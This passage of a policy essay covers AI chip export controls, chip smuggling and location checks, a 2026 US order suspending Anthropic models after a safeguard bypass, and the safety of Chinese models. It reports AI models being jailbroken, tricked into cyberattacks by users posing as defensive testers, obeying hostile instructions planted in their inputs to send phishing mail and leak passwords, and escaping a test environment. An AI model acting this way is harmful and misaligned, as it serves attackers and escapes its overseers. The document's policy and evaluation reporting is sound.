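The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) defended their record in a joint statement on 16 November, citing 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration and an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden years. Those figures show more prosecution, which is worth having, but one or two large settlements can raise the penalty total, and the figures are weak evidence of how many shipments got through.

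Enforcement looks worse in the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company that June. The first charges to name Megaspeed came in December 2026. During those two years the company signed, or at least recorded, most of the deals described above. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly left for China within a few weeks, so a two-year investigation can lead to punishment for a scheme like that but is too slow to stop it.

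Inspectors are also scarce. For years, BIS had only one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia, as CNAS and others have complained. Under the new rule, the bureau must review licences for five more countries, assess rentals by February and check exemption reports from American companies. Inspectors may also be shown a warehouse of dummy equipment. Security cameras recorded the preparations for this in the Super Micro case, but a more careful group would have turned the cameras off first.

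Licences will help in one respect, by adding a second check that the buyer is genuine. Before November, an exporter to Malaysia often had to satisfy only its own compliance department. Now it must also satisfy a government official, who can ask why a small company needs $500 million of servers and refuse the licence if the answer is poor. Forged papers can deceive an official too, but lying on a licence application is a separate crime, and a named person is responsible for it.

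### Checking where a chip is

Engineers have proposed a check that does not depend on the owner's honesty. Each chip contains a secret key that lets it sign messages in a way no other chip can imitate. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

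This is precise enough for the usual smuggling routes. Johor is next to Singapore, while Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. Rerouting the signal through Malaysia would only add to the delay. The method is weaker near a border, because a chip just inside southern China might pass for one in northern Vietnam unless several trusted computers are nearby.

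Such a check would have exposed the dummy servers at once, because thousands of them would have failed to respond. Someone with a hair dryer can move a serial-number sticker to another server, but not a key inside a chip. Inspectors also wouldn't have needed to visit the warehouse.

A location check would have missed Apex's rentals, because the chips would have responded promptly from Malaysia while Alibaba used them from anywhere. Location checks therefore cover only physical diversion. The remote-access limit has to cover the rest, and it relies on operators to report their customers truthfully.

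Chips that never respond are a harder problem. Some will have broken, some will be on networks cut off from the internet for good security reasons, and some will be in China. The test result doesn't show which is which, so someone has to visit or demand an explanation. A smuggler could also falsely report chips as scrapped, unless inspectors saw them destroyed. Older chips won't respond either unless their owners install new software, and an owner who has already sold them to China won't do that. A well-funded laboratory might also extract a chip's key and use it to respond from somewhere else, though doing so for thousands of chips would be expensive.

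The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The bill would give BIS, which is short-staffed, a list of suspicious chips instead of a list of buyers. That would be an improvement as long as BIS has people to follow up.

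Nvidia objects to building remote controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A feature that only reports location is less dangerous than one that can switch a chip off, but buyers may not believe that reporting location is all it does. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China, contained tracking or shutdown features. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf could raise the same worry, and a Chinese supplier could offer them chips that do not report their location to the US government.

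## Controls on models: from weights to the June 2026 order

A location check can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but nothing similar exists for copied model weights. The US government has nevertheless tried twice to control models as well as chips. In January 2025 it wrote a rule on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone.

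### Copying a model

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). At one byte per weight, it would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under 40 minutes. The 2025 rule's test for data-centre connections was whether a thief could take the model within six months. For a file this large, any connection faster than about 180 kilobytes a second would have been fast enough.

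A thief also needs chips to run the model, so chip controls give some protection. They do little to stop a thief from running a single copy, because three servers with eight H200s each have enough memory to hold 2.8 terabytes of weights. Serving millions of users or training a successor takes far more chips.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to come back for newer ones, as a chip buyer does for newer chips. The stolen model will fall behind newer models but keep any dangerous abilities it had when it was stolen.

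Most people use advanced models without holding either chips or weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or an API (a programming interface). The developer can watch for misuse, block particular requests and close accounts, much as the supervisors of the American Cray in India's weather centre could turn users away. This gives the supplier much more control than selling chips or handing over weights does.

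### The 2025 control on weights

The January 2025 rule created a new export class, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that sending weights abroad raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. It thought the risk was probably greatest for the largest and most advanced models, so it set a threshold. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

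The rule exempted open-weight models, partly because of their value to researchers and partly because a licence cannot keep a file in the country once it is on the internet. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. Refusing to export a model makes little sense when foreigners can download a better one. The control would therefore cover less as open-weight models improved, and a Chinese developer could narrow it by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

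An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send weights anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries. BIS wanted this because American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also wanted the weights to be kept in secure buildings there.

Two provisions addressed ways around the control. One extended it to weights produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology. The other, described in Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, was a warning sign for cloud companies in the United States, where a foreign company could have its American subsidiary rent chips, train a model and take the weights home without importing any hardware.

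A licence requirement restricts companies that want to send weights abroad, but it doesn't stop theft. Most of the protection would therefore have come from the storage conditions, which no operator ever had to meet. After Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it themselves, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States now has detailed limits on the chips that train frontier models but no export class for the models' weights.

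### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was better than human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations used it to repair their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit new models for government testing 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

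On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing any Mythos or Fable model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A finding by Amazon researchers that they could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards reportedly prompted the letter.

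The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian working in Ohio. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

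Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the incompatible accounts the two sides gave over the weekend. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He said the flaw gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

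On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first because its users were known, while the public version stayed off. The partners operated or defended critical infrastructure, and all of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, apparently without a formal order.

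A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was discussing their access with the government.

### Can using a model be an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular risky buyers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered all foreigners for two families of models that had previously faced no export restrictions.

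The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation against people in every country.

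Commerce did not rely on 4E091, although it was still in the regulations at the time. That class covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive, so it would have been a poor fit.

Rozenshtein asks what the government was controlling. If it was the weights, the order could reach only the foreign employees with access to them, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. If it was dangerous answers, the government had a plausible argument. Export law treats information as technology when it is necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and that could include instructions for a cyberattack. But Fable's safeguards were already supposed to block those answers, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the safeguards did not work, which was the point in dispute.

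The broadest possibility is that any foreign use of the running model counts as an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided that the user received no source code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over foreign remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

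Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that export law assumes one party hands an identifiable item to another. A hosted model is a service that people can use at any time. The November 2026 rule on rented chips got round much of this difficulty by requiring a licence to ship the chips if the seller knew who would be renting them, but there is no shipment to license when a user in Toronto asks Fable a question.

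Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down. Commerce withdrew the order within weeks, so a court may never decide the main question. Mayer Brown says the order could be read narrowly, as addressing only these models' offensive abilities, or broadly, in a way that could cover almost any AI service with foreign users. The firm suggests that BIS publish a temporary export classification with technical criteria, so that other developers would know what concerns the government.

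The order also abandoned country tiers. Under the 2025 rule, British and Japanese companies could have moved American-made weights between most countries without a licence. The June 2026 order treated a British safety tester the same as a Russian intelligence officer. The exemption of 26 June created a favoured group, but Washington chose its members organisation by organisation, starting with American ones.

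### Allied reactions

Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost it again within days.

On his way to the G7 summit in Evian on 14 June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Three days later, President Macron led talks at the summit with the other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes a plan to give vetted foreign partners access to the strongest models. The plan would bring back country tiers, this time for models, and Chatham House expects it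 to increase fears of a gap between those inside and outside the scheme.

Washington was probably not aiming the order at its allies, since Americans lost Fable 5 for as long as Europeans did and OpenAI also came under pressure. Some Europeans described the order as a kill switch against their continent, but Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects that reading and thinks the government may have had a legitimate security concern, even if it overreacted. Whatever the motive, a hospital or ministry that depends on the model still loses access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

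The order's effect on allied policy is less clear. The EU had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative at the start of June, before the letter, and Carney already had a target of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States. The order gave both a better argument for these plans.

### How companies and states hedged

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every program that might call a frontier model, including those inside sales software and coding tools. It also advised them to check which foreign employees had access, reroute requests to another model and keep records of the switch. A company that has made these changes once can change suppliers much faster the next time, so even a short cutoff may weaken an American developer's hold on its customers.

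States have fewer options. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A government that matched today's best model would need at least double the budget a year later to keep up. They recommend combining cheaper measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects, and domestic data centres that run models trained elsewhere.

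Their other main hedge is to keep an open-weight model in reserve. No foreign government can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, says that Chinese competitors gained ground while the US government confused its own industry. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this hedge is more capable than people assume but also more exposed politically.

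This hedge could matter more for safety than the 18 days. Foreign users of Fable 5 sent requests to a company that kept the data for 30 days to investigate misuse and could end access at once. If those users move to an open-weight model they run themselves, nobody outside can see what they are doing. A careful ministry might run the model responsibly, but anyone else can get the same file and remove its safeguards. No public count exists of how many organisations moved, and 18 days may have been too short for many to do so. A second or third order of this kind would probably have a larger effect than the first.

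### Did the order reduce the danger?

There is a fairly strong case for controlling the use of models as well as their weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The group had tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Controls on weights or chips would not have stopped the attackers, who stole no weights and needed no smuggled chips.

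A nationality rule probably would not have stopped the attackers either, because people willing to lie to the model about their purpose would also lie to the company about their nationality. The June order kept foreign attackers out only because it kept everyone out. A lasting version would need identity checks on all users, including Americans.

The order led to some tighter safety measures. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing. The 2025 chip rule had required nothing similar. The promises are voluntary, and some extend the work Anthropic had done with government testers for nearly two years. But the prospect of losing its market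 probably motivated the company, and if Sacks is right that it had refused an informal request, gentler pressure had already failed.

Whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify a recall is a separate question. Anthropic says that every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the most serious result in the Amazon report, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought they showed ordinary defensive work. The government described the bypass as more serious but published no evidence for that. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this bypass, but a more dangerous one may exist. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a technique that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour.

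Much of the harm fell on defenders. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. American Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski think organisations already receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix them, so losing access may have done less damage than one would expect from those totals.

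The order's exclusion of foreign safety testers is harder to defend. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the order shut out foreign institutes just when those safeguards were in question. The 2013 control on intrusion software had the same fault, since it threatened to restrict people who repair software flaws along with those who exploit them. The British institute and its American counterpart continued to work together after the order, and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

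The new filter has a cost as well. It wrongly blocks more harmless coding requests, which Fable 5 then passes to an older model.

The order may also discourage people from reporting problems. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power, made the finding that led to the worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's main product. The next team that finds a weakness may prefer to tell the developer privately. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started work on a common scale that would make the consequences of reporting more predictable. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first two, while Sacks would presumably score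 it much higher. The scale wouldn't settle that dispute, but it would give both sides the same criteria to argue about.

Politics made the order harder to accept as a safety decision. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, treated the June letter as proof that he had been right. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the security concern was real and went beyond one company, but it also shows that the government treated the two developers differently without a published standard.

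The two sides agreed on more in principle than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's statement of 12 June accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have this power and to use it after outside testers had assessed a model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way of judging these risks and some remedies short of a shutdown. Export law is poorly suited to providing them because it applies when something reaches a foreigner. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and an export order would not have prevented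 the accident.

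## China: did exclusion produce less safe AI?

The June 2026 order cut off both allies and rivals, but American chip controls have aimed mainly at China since 2022. China also has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. If cutting a country off pushes it to build AI with less care and less outside scrutiny, the effect should show up in China first. Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but it is much less clear that the controls are the reason.

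### How excluded China has been

The United States has never cut China off completely from AI chips. The October 2022 rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which calculated as quickly as the H100 but had slower connections. Chinese companies could buy it without a licence until the October 2023 rule stopped considering connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370, or 15 percent of the H100's. Its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was much better suited to running models than to training them.

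| Date | American decision | Best Nvidia chip China could buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100, H100 and similar chips | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Licences for the A800 and H800 too | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Nothing suited to large data centres |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with a licence |

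The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The January 2026 rule went further, because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), exporters must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before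 export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. None of these conditions concerns what models the buyer will train or how it will test them.

Few chips arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By then the main obstacle was China's own restrictions. China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s in August, but most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

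Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason. The $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s at roughly $30,000 each, the price Megaspeed's subsidiary agreed to pay. Another 600,000 H200s, four times the number of H100s xAI had in Colossus in mid-2025, were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. So for much of 2026 China's government was keeping the H200 out, while Washington still refused to allow sales of anything better.

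### Chips from Huawei and SMIC

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes slower chips than Nvidia and far fewer of them, so the two shortfalls multiply. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030, mainly by linking far more chips into one system, but think it unlikely to catch up because export controls restrict the steps that would help it most.

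The chipmaker SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's processors. Without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, it must use repeated exposures, which take longer and spoil more chips. Huawei also needs fast memory, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

SMIC does not publish how many advanced chips it makes, so outsiders infer the number from Huawei's output, and their estimates vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. If Huawei met that plan, its 910C output for the year would equal the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and the H200 is the faster chip.

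Chinese suppliers are winning their home market. Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) identifies Cambricon, a smaller designer, as the other likely winner. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to take nearly all of the Chinese market. But market share doesn't measure quantity, so Chinese companies can buy almost all their chips at home and still have much less computing power than their American rivals.

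### How far behind are Chinese models?

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved, taking the difficulty of the tasks into account. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of only two months.

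CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The commerce secretary used CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek to declare that American AI "dominates". But CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI, which doesn't run export controls, arrives at nearly the same number.

Percentage comparisons make the gap look much smaller. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the index's figure of 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These figures are easy to misread because the best models all score near the top of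 many older tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent on a set of science questions, but they scored 78 and 44 percent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

After Kimi K3's release in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that the American lead might have collapsed. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. It blamed export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Both could have been right when they were published, since a single release can change the gap substantially.

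On any of these estimates, Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, but their models are only months behind. They also have less private investment, $12.4 billion against $285.9 billion in the United States according to the Stanford report, although that leaves out Chinese state funding. Published research, distillation, smuggled and rented chips, and more efficient methods all help Chinese developers keep up.

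### Did the controls speed up China's own industry?

China was trying to make its own chips before the controls began. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014. In 2015, its Made in China 2025 industrial plan set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025, and a 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018.

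The controls changed who would buy Huawei's chips. A Chinese internet company had little reason to rewrite its software for them while it could order Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He was lobbying against the controls, but the later figures also suggest a decline. Each large customer that switches brings Huawei revenue and finds bugs for it to fix.

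When Washington offered China the H200, a much better chip, the Chinese government held back most of the shipments to protect its own suppliers. This supports the Institute for Progress's argument that China would pursue self-reliance whatever the United States did. But Beijing might also have been reacting to Washington banning a chip and then allowing it again within three months. If supply had always been reliable, China's internet companies would have had a stronger case for importing chips.

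Scarcity probably also pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. In September 2025, CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best. Seven months later, it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than an American model on five of seven benchmarks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, not to the most advanced chips. DeepSeek is a weaker example than it seems, though, because the chips it used to train its V3 model calculated as fast as H100s. Its technical report says it used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the 2022 rule.

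Chinese developers say the controls slow them down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knows less about the world than the best closed models because it had less training compute. A month later, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. These developers want more chips and so have reason to complain, but a technical paper is an unlikely place to lobby. Chatham House, which thinks the controls will largely fail, accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power.

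The first claim is therefore half right. The controls moved demand to Chinese chipmakers sooner than Beijing's plans alone would have, and they probably improved Chinese engineering. But they also left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would have had under open trade, and for frontier models this seems to be the larger effect.

### What the official tests found

The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises.

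The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Zhipu AI and the best open-weight model at hacking until then, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, on any of the flaws. The leading American models reached it on 20 flaws, on average.

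The second exercise simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders or alarms, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly protected organisations by itself once someone had given it access.

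Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to see their full capabilities. The results therefore show that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking and did not refuse. They do not show how often the public versions of the American models would have refused, as Woodward and Rogoyski also point out.

Other tests fill part of that gap. In September 2025 CAISI tested R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to obey hostile instructions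 planted in material they came across. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

A year later, UK AISI found much the same with newer models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards barely slowed testing of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous.

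There is strong evidence that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards, at least for hacking and malicious requests. Nearly all of it comes from two governments, one of which imposes the controls, but the methods are public and anyone with the weights can repeat most of the tests.

### Rules, promises and grades

China regulates AI despite the weak safeguards. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of chatbots offered to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion, and register them with the internet regulator. Under an official technical standard, a company compiles at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate list of questions it should not answer. In 2026, no US federal law required anything comparable before release, although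 California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

The Chinese tests mostly cover content, including political content. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models, which fits those priorities. A separate government framework, first issued in 2024, discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is only guidance. The chatbot rules also don't apply to a model that a company offers only abroad, and they can't bind someone abroad who has downloaded the weights.

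Chinese companies' safety commitments are more limited. Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which commit developers to publishing how they will handle severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework for frontier risks in 2025, with thresholds for halting work. But by the end of that year, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published nothing comparable to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

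The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks outside experts to grade developers on safety. Its December 2025 index gave these marks:

| Developer | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D |
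| Meta | United States | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | D− |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The grades favour companies that publish documents, so they may be too low for companies that do safety work without describing it. Even so, the Chinese companies' grades look similar to those of xAI and Meta, which could buy as many chips as they could afford.

### Would more chips have made Chinese AI safer?

Comparison with companies that have plenty of chips is the best available evidence on what would have happened without controls. If a shortage of chips explained poor safety practice, the companies with the most chips should do better, but xAI, which owns the Colossus supercomputer, got a D for safety. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of its existing computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI, but Fortune reported the next year that the research team never received it. Companies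 with plenty of chips still tend to use them to build stronger models.

Testing itself is also cheap, and no developer skipped a test like UK AISI's simulated network for lack of chips. UK AISI put the cost of one long run through that network at about $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Attackers pay the same low prices, which is bad for defenders.

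Some safety work does take computing power. A hosted model needs filters that read requests and answers, and in Anthropic's early tests its filters added about 24 percent to the computing power needed to run the model. That would be a noticeable burden for a company in Lin's position, with most of its chips busy serving customers. Research on how models behave internally also takes chips. More chips might have led to a little of both, but nothing in the companies' public commitments suggests they were waiting for hardware to do this work.

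More chips would almost certainly have made Chinese models more capable. A version of Kimi K3 trained on several times the compute, with the same safeguards that stopped nothing, might have completed some of the 20 full exploits that the American models managed. The strongest safety argument for the controls is that they keep weakly guarded models less capable. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It measured that gap at four to seven months for hacking in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

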